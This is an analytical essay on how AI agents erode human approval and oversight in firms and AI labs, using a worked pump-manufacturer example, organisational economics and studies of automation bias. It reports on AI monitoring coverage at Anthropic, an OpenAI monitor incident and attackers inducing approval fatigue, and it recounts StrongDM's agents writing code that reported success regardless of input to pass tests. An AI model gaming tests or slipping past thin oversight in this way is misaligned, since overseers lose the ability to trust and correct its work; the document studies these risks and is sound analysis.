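Suppose the office work on a pump order takes 9 hours and approval takes another hour, for 10 hours in all. Most of the approval hour is waiting, because the order sits in the purchasing manager's queue and she then spends about three minutes on it. Now the firm installs AI agents that do the other work 20 times faster:

9/20 + 1 = 1.45 hours

Approval now takes 60 of the order's 87 minutes, or 69 percent of the total, compared with 10 percent before. The manager works as fast as she did, but anyone at the firm who looks for the cause of delays will now find that it is her approval.

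Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about parallel computing in 1967. If a share *p* of a process becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. When *p* is 0.9 and *s* is 20, the whole process becomes 6.9 times faster. As long as approval takes an hour, even infinitely fast agents couldn't make the pump order more than 10 times faster.

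Doubling the agents' speed again would save 13.5 minutes per order, while removing the approval would save 60 and cut the order to 27 minutes. In the manual firm, removing the approval would have cut the time only from 10 hours to 9, so the firm had little reason to argue with the auditor about it.

At Anthropic, human code review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. An idle agent costs far less than an idle employee, so the waiting mostly means slower work.

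A firm can shorten the wait without giving up the approval. If someone at the pump manufacturer read each order as soon as it was ready, the order would take about 30 minutes in total, almost as fast as with no approval. But reading 400 orders a day at three minutes each takes 20 hours, which is full-time work for two and a half people. A firm that bought the system to save on staff may not want to hire them.

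The speed may not matter much either. If the factory needs three weeks to build and ship a pump, the chemical plant won't notice whether the paperwork took 27 minutes or 87. Delays in paperwork matter most in businesses whose product is information, such as software or insurance quotes. At the pump manufacturer they would matter mainly for price quotes and urgent spare parts.

### Formal and real authority

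A firm can keep the right to approve decisions and still lose control of them. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for instance, have formal authority over the board but usually know too little to use it.

In their model, a superior hires a subordinate to find a project for the organisation. At first all the projects look the same to both of them, and some are bad enough that neither would pick one at random. Each then investigates, and learns either how good every project is or nothing. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*.

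If the superior is informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate recommends. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his own favourite and she accepts it. She could refuse, but she expects his choice to be better than doing nothing, and she has no way of finding a better one. If neither is informed, they do nothing. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability

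(1 − *E*)*e*

In this example, the purchasing manager is the superior and the system is the subordinate. The system finds a workable order 95 percent of the time, so *e* is 0.95. The table compares a manager who understands 80 percent of the orders with one who understands 10 percent.

| Who determines the order | *E* = 0.8 | *E* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The manager | 80% | 10% |
| The system | 19% | 85.5% |
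| Neither, so no order goes out | 1% | 4.5% |

In both columns, the manager can refuse any order, and her name is on every order that goes out. Kenneth Paqvalén, Aptitude Software's finance chief, described the same position to CFO Upside, saying that if AI produces a wrong number, "it's still my name on the financial statements, not the AI vendor's."

*E* could easily fall this far. Before the firm joined its tools, the buyers brought the manager their unusual orders and explained them, so she understood most of what she signed. Without the buyers, she has to investigate for herself. If that takes ten minutes per order, she can understand 48 orders in an eight-hour day, which is 12 percent of 400. Aghion and Tirole list this kind of overload, along with urgency, among the factors that give subordinates more real authority. The sooner a project will become obsolete, the less time the superior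 spends investigating it, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she approves it without checking.

### Why a sensible manager checks less

The model also gives a reason for *E* to fall when the manager has plenty of time. Her expected payoff from an order is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − the cost of her effort

*B* is the profit from her own best choice, and *α* is the share of that profit she can expect when the subordinate gets his way. Aghion and Tirole call *α* congruence because it measures how closely the two parties' interests agree. Being informed gets her *B* instead of *eαB*, so it is worth (1 − *eα*)*B*.

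Suppose the best choice on an order is worth $1,000, and the system's workable choices are worth 90 percent of that on average. If the system finds a workable choice only half the time, being informed is worth $550 to the manager. If it finds one 95 percent of the time, being informed is worth $145. So as the system improves, a manager who values her time will investigate less, which is the right decision by her own accounting.

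Losing control can still benefit the firm. When *E* falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the expected profit on the order falls from about $971 to $870, before subtracting the cost of the manager's time. The firm gains if understanding the order would take more than about $101 of her time. But this depends on *α*. If the system's choices achieve only half of the best profit, the same fall in *E* costs about $368 per order. In the model the superior knows *α*, but in practice a manager who approves orders without investigating them gets little evidence of what better orders would have earned.

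Some of the model's other assumptions also fit an AI system imperfectly:

- Information is all or nothing. A real manager knows a little about most orders, and may spot an absurd quantity without understanding the forecast.
- The subordinate's favourite project is acceptable to the superior. If some proposals could ruin her, she shouldn't approve blindly. Aghion and Tirole point out that she can then use her formal authority to demand evidence that a proposal isn't one of the harmful ones.
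- The subordinate has interests of his own, such as perks or his career. A purchasing agent may have none, but it can still differ from the firm in what it aims for, for example by seeking the lowest price when the firm cares more about delivery dates.
- The subordinate chooses how hard to work. In the paper, *e* rises as *E* falls, because someone whose boss rarely overrules him has more reason to investigate. The table above holds *e* fixed.

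In Aghion and Tirole's central trade-off, a superior who interferes less loses control but gains initiative from her subordinate. The most important difference between software and a human subordinate is that overruling software presumably doesn't reduce its initiative. So a firm that stops interfering gives up the same control and gains no extra initiative, but it saves the manager's time.

Level 4, where the system acts alone within limits, resembles what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. The subordinate starts without prior approval, and the superior can stop him later at a cost. She does so only when the loss from letting him continue would exceed that cost. If cancelling the order for seals costs $500, a manager who discovers a $300 mistake in it will let the order stand, even though she has the authority to cancel it.

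Aghion and Tirole expect firms to delegate a decision when it matters little to the superior or when she can trust the subordinate with it. They note that company divisions often control their own purchasing and manufacturing, while headquarters keeps control of long-term investment and bargaining with unions. By the same logic, the pump manufacturer would let a system order seals long before it let one choose the site of a new factory. This logic is reassuring about any single decision, but less so about hundreds of small decisions a day.

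### Competition between firms

A firm might accept slower orders for the sake of oversight if its rivals did the same. But if a rival drops its approval step and sends quotes in 27 minutes instead of 87, a chemical plant with a leaking pump could well buy from whoever answers first. Pistillo and colleagues argue that each further automated step makes the remaining human steps a greater competitive disadvantage, and that this disadvantage is greatest when an early lead could become permanent.

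Competition can also reward a bad decision for years. At 250 working days a year, the pump manufacturer handles 100,000 orders. Suppose dropping approval saves $3 an order, or $300,000 a year, but brings a 10 percent chance each year of a $5 million loss that approval would have prevented. The loss averages $500,000 a year, which is more than the saving, so dropping approval is a mistake. Yet in nine years out of ten, the firm reports $300,000 more profit than a rival that kept approval. It has a 59 percent chance of getting through five years without the loss, and by then the rival's board may doubt that approval is worth its cost.

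This pressure is weak where customers care more about reliability than speed, or can't easily switch supplier. A chemical plant that has tested and approved one make of pump won't change to another to save an hour. The pressure is also weak where mistakes are frequent and quickly noticed, because they harm the careless firm before its rivals copy it. And if a law or a large customer requires human approval from every supplier, no firm loses business by keeping it.

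Governments may hesitate to impose such a rule if they think it would slow their economies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls successful AI adoption a determining factor in national strength, and a government that agrees has a reason to let firms set their own approval rules.

### Amazon's Hands off the Wheel

Amazon's retail division handed its purchasing to software years before companies had language-model agents. Its vendor managers dealt with suppliers and decided how much to order. Ralf Herbrich, who led machine learning at Amazon, worked on predictions to help them. According to TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, the predictions improved by trial and error until Amazon added them to the managers' tools, which showed how many units of each product to stock in each region. The managers still made the decision,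 which is level 1 on the five-level scale.

In 2015, Amazon renamed its Yoda project Hands off the Wheel and wanted the managers to let the system do the ordering. Senior executives soon set high targets for the share of retail employees' actions that should be entirely hands-off. Reworked reports that Amazon also discouraged manual interventions. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that by June 2018 the company had shifted demand forecasting, inventory orders and price negotiation to algorithms. "Computers know what to buy and when to buy," former Amazon executive Neil Ackerman said in MIT Technology Review's *Amazon's automation goes white collar*.

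A target for hands-off actions saves time, but it also gives vendor managers less reason to investigate forecasts. A manager who investigates a forecast and finds it wrong can correct the order, but the correction counts against her target. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Amazon lowered the value of being informed for the people who had been making the decisions.

Amazon's senior executives, however, chose the programme, named it and measured its progress. They kept their authority over it even as the vendor managers lost real authority over orders. A firm can evidently hand over a very large number of decisions on purpose while its top managers track how far the change has gone.

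Its effect on jobs is less clear. MIT Technology Review says that the retail team shrank as algorithms took over. Quartz attributes the change partly to the growth of Amazon Marketplace, where outside sellers offer their own goods, so Amazon has less to buy. Amazon says on its own site that it wanted to free people to build new products, not to eliminate jobs.

Amazon says its supply chain system now forecasts demand each day for more than 400 million products. Looking at each forecast for one second would take nearly 14,000 people working eight-hour days. Amazon also says that accuracy improved 15-fold in the two years after it introduced deep learning, although such a figure depends heavily on how one measures accuracy.

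Retail forecasts are unusually well suited to being handed to a system. Amazon can tell from sales within weeks whether a forecast for toasters was right, and it can sell any surplus at a discount. Zillow had to wait months to learn what its houses would sell for, and its errors all went in the same direction. For the pump manufacturer, forecasting demand for standard seals is similar to forecasting toaster sales. Changing a seal that has to resist acid for ten years is different, because the evidence that the change was wrong may arrive long after the system has made it in a thousand other pumps.

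### AI companies hand over their own research

The most detailed recent figures on delegation come from companies that build AI. In a November 2026 report written to alert policymakers, Pistillo and colleagues call the delegation of AI research and development to AI agents a "handoff". They divide it into doing the work, reviewing the work, and making decisions such as which experiments to run or whether to release a model.

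Pistillo and colleagues find that the AI companies are close to fully handing off the work itself. By November, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. These numbers measure quantity, and Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that their relation to research progress is uncertain.

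A better measure is how much the AI does without detailed direction. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an index Anthropic published in September, which rates work from 0, where AI has no part, to 5, where no human is involved. In August, Claude was at level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", for 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* notes that this figure includes the 26 percent at level 4, so for roughly two thirds of the work Claude did large parts under close human direction.

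In the 26 percent figure, "leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, and Anthropic says Claude isn't fully autonomous in any part of the work it measured. This is closer to level 2 or 3 than to level 4 on the scale for the pump manufacturer. The figure therefore doesn't support the conclusion Pistillo and colleagues draw from it, that companies increasingly hand safety assessments and deployment decisions to AI agents. They also call decision-making the least advanced part of the handoff and say that people still set the general direction and make the consequential decisions about whether to go ahead.

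Their figures on review are better supported. They say that people review less than 0.01 percent of the agents' activity. At Anthropic, an automated system flags about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, which is one or two in every thousand, so the weekly total must be between 50 and 100 million. Human reviewers see about 50 of the flagged transcripts each week. That is at most one in a million of all transcripts, or a hundredth of 0.01 percent.

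But these are reviews by dedicated safety staff. Engineers evidently also check what their agents produce, since human code review has become Anthropic's bottleneck. Mint reports that another automated monitor screens every agent action before it happens. In August the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 actions. AI therefore does nearly all of the first screening for dangerous behaviour at Anthropic, and people see a tiny selection of what it finds.

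Handing review to an AI system can improve it in some respects. The Decoder reports that Anthropic examined the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website claude.ai and found that automatic review by Claude would have stopped roughly one in three. All of these bugs had got past the checks in place at the time, so that would be a real gain, although the other two thirds would still have got through.

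Even when monitoring works, people can be slow to act on it. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. In that time, the pump manufacturer's system would process about 625 transactions.

Pistillo and colleagues expect the handoff to be complete soon, citing company forecasts of 2027 to 2028. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is more cautious about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with full autonomy: "We are not there yet, and recursive self-improvement is not inevitable." Pistillo and colleagues worry most that an AI with goals its developers didn't intend could pass those goals on to the systems it helps to build.

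All the figures from Anthropic need some caution, since the company chose what to measure and took the measurements from its own records, including Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that it is risky to have AI evaluate work that AI produced.

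### How far the comparison carries

Ordinary firms differ from AI companies in ways that should mostly slow the transfer of decisions to AI systems. AI companies believe that an early lead could become permanent, whereas a pump manufacturer doesn't expect that from faster purchasing. Programmers can test code automatically and restore an earlier version if it fails, but a firm can't reverse an order with a supplier that way. Companies whose shares trade publicly in the United States also have to keep internal controls over their accounts, while most of what AI companies disclose about their research agents is voluntary. And an AI purchasing agent doesn't build its own successor, so it can't pass on its faults in the way Pistillo and colleagues fear.

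AI companies employ many of the people who understand these systems best. If these companies can't read most of what their agents do, a three-person finance department that buys its agents from a vendor probably can't either.

It is also unclear how much even AI companies gain from faster work. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress this way would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research disputes this estimate in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that making labour about five times faster would be enough. By either estimate, overall progress speeds up much less than labour does, so some of the pressure to remove human steps may come from exaggerated hopes.

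### Adoption among other firms

Most firms are far from this point. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI, and most still answer no. Those that answer yes may be using it for much less than placing orders. Even among the customers SAP quoted in October, the system mostly suggests or prepares actions, and a person still decides.

Firms that go further may see no change in their profits, at least at first. The pump manufacturer, for example, could install its agents and find a year later that its profit hasn't changed. According to The Decoder, Anthropic itself points to research by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that developers tend to overestimate how much AI raises their productivity.

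The disappointing profits could mean that the agents aren't much use yet, or that their benefits take more than a year to appear. Amdahl's law suggests another explanation, that the agents sped up part of the work and the orders then waited for approval. Managers who think the agents don't work will stop buying them, while those who blame the approval queue will want to shorten it. In that case, disappointing profits could speed up the transfer of decisions to the system.

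Surveys and usage data from AI vendors give a more dramatic picture. Claims Journal's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that 77 percent of companies' use of Claude through Anthropic's programming interface followed automation patterns, often with "full task delegation". A high share is to be expected, because developers use that interface to build Claude into other software. The data also cover only firms that already use Claude, so they can't show how many firms delegate work to AI. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* found that 57 percent of organisations used agents for work beyond chat and single-step automation, based on a survey of more than 500 technical leaders in late 2025. Technical leaders are probably more enthusiastic about agents than the average financial controller.

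Garner Health, the healthcare company with seven finance staff, is an example of an advanced finance department. Besides its work on the reconciliations and the monthly close, Claude produces the company's revised forecasts and performance dashboards. Jake Shuster, the finance chief, told CFO Upside that he is working towards the rigour of a public company, though he has no plans to list Garner's shares soon. Garner has moved to a larger accounting system and hired PwC as its auditor.

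That is one interview with a satisfied user, and Shuster didn't say how many people he would need without Claude or how often it makes mistakes. He also didn't describe Claude approving payments or changing its own limits. His staff decide how the automated processes should work and judge the results, which he said requires "the expertise to understand what good looks like". In Aghion and Tirole's model, that expertise keeps *E* from falling to zero. Shuster's accountants presumably acquired it by doing reconciliations themselves, and new hires will have fewer to do.

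## Why human approval becomes a formality

Even an accountant who knows what a good reconciliation looks like needs time to check one. The pump manufacturer's three finance staff have only 43 seconds per transaction. Suppose a careful check takes 8 minutes, because the reviewer has to open the purchase order, compare the quantity with the forecast and sometimes call the warehouse. The three have 1,440 minutes between them each day, so they can check 180 of the 2,000 transactions, or 9 percent. If the firm requires human approval for every transaction, they will approve the other 1,820 without checking them.

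### How many errors pass before anyone sees one

Say the system gets one transaction in 1,000 wrong, or two a day. How soon the staff find out depends on the error rate *p* and on *d*, the chance that a reviewer who checks a wrong transaction notices the error. Each check finds an error with probability *pd*. If the staff pick transactions at random and errors occur independently, the chance that *n* checks find nothing is (1 − *pd*)^*n*. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error, that figure has to fall to 5 percent, so the number of checks needed is

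*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *pd*)

| Error rate *p* | Chance of noticing *d* | Checks needed | Working days at 180 a day | Errors made by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 299 | 1.7 | 33 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 2,995 | 17 | 33 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 5,990 | 33 | 67 |

A more accurate system doesn't reduce the number in the last column. Errors are ten times rarer in the second row than in the first, but finding one takes ten times as long, so about 33 occur before one is found in both cases. The firm can only reduce that number by checking a larger share of transactions or getting better at noticing errors.

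These figures are for near-certain discovery. With *p* at 0.1 percent and *d* at 1, the first discovery comes after five or six days on average. The staff can also do better than picking at random, for instance by checking large orders and new suppliers first. That wouldn't have helped with the 100 seals the system bought after mistaking a distributor's question for an order, because both orders looked like any other order for seals.

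A firm that wants to stop checking first has to show that errors are rare, which itself takes many checks. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on how to measure the time that AI saves, points out that showing an error rate to be below *q* with 95 percent confidence takes about 3/*q* consecutive error-free checks. To show a rate below 0.1 percent, the pump manufacturer would need 3,000 such checks, which would take its whole finance department 17 days. If the vendor then replaced the underlying model, the manufacturer would have to start the count again.

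Lijo also calculates when checking is worthwhile. If a reviewer needs *k* minutes on average to find an error when there is one, repairing it takes *R* minutes, and dealing with an undetected error later takes *c* minutes, checking saves time only when the error rate is above *k*/(*c* − *R*). With 5 minutes to find an error, 10 to repair it and 600 to deal with it later, the threshold is 0.85 percent. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, checking would save time only if an undetected error took more than about 84 hours to deal with. Fifty surplus seals probably wouldn't take that long, but a wrong seal in a thousand acid pumps would. So approving much of the firm's routine paperwork without checking may be sensible, provided the firm knows the error rate.

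Lijo tested how being given the wrong error rate affects checking, using an AI reviewer and short briefs with figures from company filings. When told that the drafting model made a tenth of its actual errors, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it had the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The test used one model with explicit costs in its instructions, so it doesn't show how people would behave.

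### Automation bias

The table treats *d* as a given, but automation bias lowers it, because people notice fewer errors once a machine has suggested an answer.

The clearest estimate in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the usual scale of suspicion, and showed them a suggested rating for each that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. All of them could see the images, so they had the evidence they needed to reject the wrong suggestions.

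A pathology experiment found a much smaller effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25 percent threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct answer in 38, or about 7 percent of all assessments. But the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so the rate among the misleading ones must be higher. Time pressure didn't make the experts give in more often, but it made their errors larger.

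One likely reason for the difference is that the pathologists had committed to their own estimate before they saw the machine's. The purchasing manager at the pump manufacturer is more like the radiologists, because she sees an order for 50 seals before she has thought about how many the firm needs.

In a randomised experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the 2,784 participants were also less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra work. In most approval software, accepting an order takes one click, while correcting it means reopening the order and perhaps calling someone. Showing reviewers the system's reasoning may not help. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who saw the model's reasoning were no less influenced by its biased answers, though the estimates are very imprecise.

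In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people do programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced a defect. Participants readily found defects that made a test fail, but they often missed those that passed the tests, while remaining highly confident in their own checking. The unwanted seals were similarly hard to notice because the purchase order, delivery note and invoice all agreed.

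Expert reviewers can do well under better conditions. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a trial in which general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical AI model. They judged that 6.5 percent of its responses contained clinically significant fabrications and caught most of these, and the doctor and the model together made fewer errors overall. But the cardiologists examined complex cases one at a time and did not have to approve 667 a day.

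### What people do with approval prompts

The largest body of data on approvals comes from coding agents, which can ask the user for permission before they run a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of careless approval, since most of the commands are harmless. So Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who believed they were in an ordinary coding study, and partway through each session replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers blocked about 17 percent of such commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

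Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with that automatic check. The testers were also working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and people guarding their own company's data would probably refuse more often. The low stakes don't easily explain the fall from 17 to 5 percent, though, because they were just as low at the start of the session.

The pump manufacturer's staff could check 180 transactions carefully or look at all 2,000 for 43 seconds each. If the careful check catches every error in those 180, it finds 9 percent of all errors, or about one every five and a half days. The quick look would find one every three or four days if it caught 13.6 percent of errors, but only one every ten days if it caught 5 percent. At 43 seconds each, a reviewer gets through her first 50 entries in 36 minutes, so she would spend most of the day in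 the range where the testers did worst. These rates come from shell commands and may not apply to invoices, but the comparison suggests that looking at everything is a poor use of the staff's time unless they can stay alert.

A more hopeful finding in Anthropic's data is that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. Users have opinions about plans, and they see far fewer of them than individual commands. The purchasing manager might similarly have more to say about a week's purchasing plan than about the next order in her queue.

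A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. An earlier Anthropic study, covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and that experienced users did so more often. But Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupted the agent more when something looked wrong. They may have moved from approving each step to watching for problems, which would be a reasonable change. The Decoder, however, reports that they didn't intervene much more often.

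*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same cases, the approval prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. A purchasing manager who reads "50 seals, $4,500" has the same problem, because the prompt doesn't show that the forecast behind the order counted a question as an order.

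*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation. It also mentions work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attackers who cause this fatigue on purpose. A fraudster who understood the pump manufacturer's system could send it dozens of trivial billing exceptions before submitting a false invoice.

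### Code review under an AI mandate

Experiments last hours or days, so they can't show what happens to review over a year or two. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months. He measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they go in. The company reached the target in the tenth month.

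Pull requests increased by a factor of 3.1 while reviewers increased by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many requests to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

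The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the mandate, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention for careful review, and to have approved most of the extra work with just a click.

This doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers became careless, since a reviewer can study a change closely and have nothing to say about it. After the mandate, reviewers wrote about 9 percent more comments on AI-written changes than on other changes of similar size and took about 20 percent longer to review them, so they weren't just approving AI's work without checking it. Most importantly, quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

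He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss many defects and don't capture how easy the code will be to maintain. Perhaps much of the old human review caught few important problems, or perhaps the AI reviewers caught the ones humans would have. Any harm could also take longer to appear than the ten months they observed after the mandate.

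Open-source projects show some of the same pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 percent of agent-written pull requests in popular projects, although a maintainer may read a change without leaving a record. The survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that using AI for review removes the difficulty of keeping up with the volume.

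### StrongDM's Software Factory

StrongDM, an American company whose security software controls who can access a firm's systems, has deliberately given up human code review. In February 2026, three of its engineers described a "Software Factory" whose rules forbid people to write or review code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* explains that people write specifications and step-by-step descriptions of how a customer would use the product. AI agents then write the software, and other AI models judge how often it does what the customer needed.

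StrongDM's engineers learned early on that agents will exploit a weak test. Their agents wrote code that reported success whatever the input, which passed the test but did nothing useful. So the company now hides the customer scenarios from the agents that write the code. It also built working copies of outside services such as Slack, Jira and Google Drive, and runs thousands of scenarios an hour against them without risk to the real services.

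The case for replacing human code review with automated testing, as StrongDM does, is stronger than it first sounds. A person reading code can imagine a few ways it might fail, while the test system can try thousands. Building a copy of Slack just for testing used to cost far too much, but agents have made it cheap. StrongDM's approach also avoids collecting approvals from people who haven't read the code. If reviewers already approve most changes without comment, a company may do better to have them spend their time deciding what the software should do and how to test it.

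Stanford Law School objects that the AI models that judge the code may share blind spots with the ones that write it. StrongDM's approach also needs a realistic copy of the world to test against. The pump manufacturer would find many faults by running thousands of imaginary orders through a copy of its ERP system. But someone would have to think of including a distributor who asks for a price without intending to buy. And the firm can't copy its suppliers as faithfully as StrongDM can copy a web service.

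### Skills that fade

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms. Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. As Dissanayake and colleagues summarise it, automation also takes away the experience the operator needs to step in. Bainbridge pointed out that operators take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than when they ran the process by hand. By her reasoning, a very reliable system may require the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice.

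The payables clerk at the pump manufacturer used to learn the suppliers' habits by matching their invoices. Reviewing the system's work teaches her much less. If she carefully checked 60 transactions a day and one in 1,000 contained an error, she would find one about every 17 working days. After two years she might have seen 30. A clerk hired after the system arrived would never have matched the invoices herself.

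There is still little measured evidence of such losses. In one of the best-known studies, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced AI and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so other changes at the clinics could explain part of the drop. For office work, the evidence is mostly people's own impressions. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said their coding skills were "getting rusty because I generate everything from AI."

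### Who gets the blame

A reviewer whose approval is a formality may still have to answer for the system's mistakes. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failures, even when the operator had little control over them, and that this protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

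At the pump manufacturer, the approval log would show that the controller released $9,000 for seals nobody needed, and when, but not that she had only 43 seconds to decide. Her employer might conclude that she was careless, replace her, and give her successor the same queue.

Samsami, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects*, draws on earlier research to argue that the people assigned to review a system often lack the information, time or standing to do so, and that their review then makes the system look legitimate without controlling it. Samsami wants firms to state how many items they can review alongside how many need review. For the pump manufacturer, that would be 180 out of 2,000. A board that saw this figure could still decide that 9 percent is enough, but it would be harder to blame the controller for the items that went unreviewed.

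### When overriding the system pays

All this assumes that the firm would benefit if people intervened more. Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha tested that assumption at an American car parts retailer in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020). The retailer's software identified slow-selling products to remove from its stores, but its buyers rejected more than half of the recommendations. For 12 months, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides on more than 30,000 products in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random.

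The buyers' overrides of the software cut profitability by 5.77 percent. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) attributes the loss to mature and declining products, which made up most of the range and for which the software had years of data. For products new to the market, the overrides raised profitability by more than 23 percent. The buyers helped with new parts because the software had no sales history to learn from, while they talked to suppliers, who knew what car dealers were ordering.

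Where in the process people intervene also seems to matter. In a later experiment at a spare parts chain, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele let merchants correct the forecast that went into the inventory software, which raised profitability by an average of 4.92 percent compared with leaving the software alone (*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, 2025). The two experiments tested different decisions, so they don't prove that correcting inputs always works better than overriding outputs, but it probably would at the pump manufacturer. A planner who calls the distributor and removes the 100 pumps from the forecast prevents unneeded purchases and frees the production line, while a manager who rejects one order for seals leaves the other errors in place.

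Tests at the online fashion retailer Zalando also had mixed results. Zalando's software sets most prices, and category managers can override them. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) first blocked a selection of overrides that an algorithm predicted would do badly, across 32,000 products, and profits rose. They then blocked all overrides on part of a range of 650,000 products. Revenue fell, and profits didn't change significantly. Most of the researchers worked for Zalando, but the results don't make either the managers or the software look especially good.

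Zalando also has an approval step. After category managers choose discounts, pricing managers approve or reject them in batches that can contain thousands of products, checking only whether the overall level of discounts suits the country. Huelden and colleagues count the category managers' choices as human interventions in pricing, but not the approvals.

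## What tests of AI-run businesses have found

The experiments with buyers and merchants compared people and software on one kind of decision at a time. Since early 2025, researchers have given AI agents a whole business to run, or a company's books to keep. In most of these tests no person approves the agents' decisions, so the tests show roughly what the pump manufacturer's system might do if its staff stopped intervening. They also give some idea of which mistakes a manager could find in ordinary reports on cash, sales and stock, and how late.

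### A shop in an office

Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an AI model runs a vending machine business, and then tried the same thing with a real shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic wanted to know whether a model could work for days or weeks without human help, since much of a model's economic value depends on that. Willison's *Project Vend* lists the agent's tools, which included notes, web search, Slack messaging with customers, and control over prices. The agent's instructions were to make a profit and not to let its balance fall below zero.

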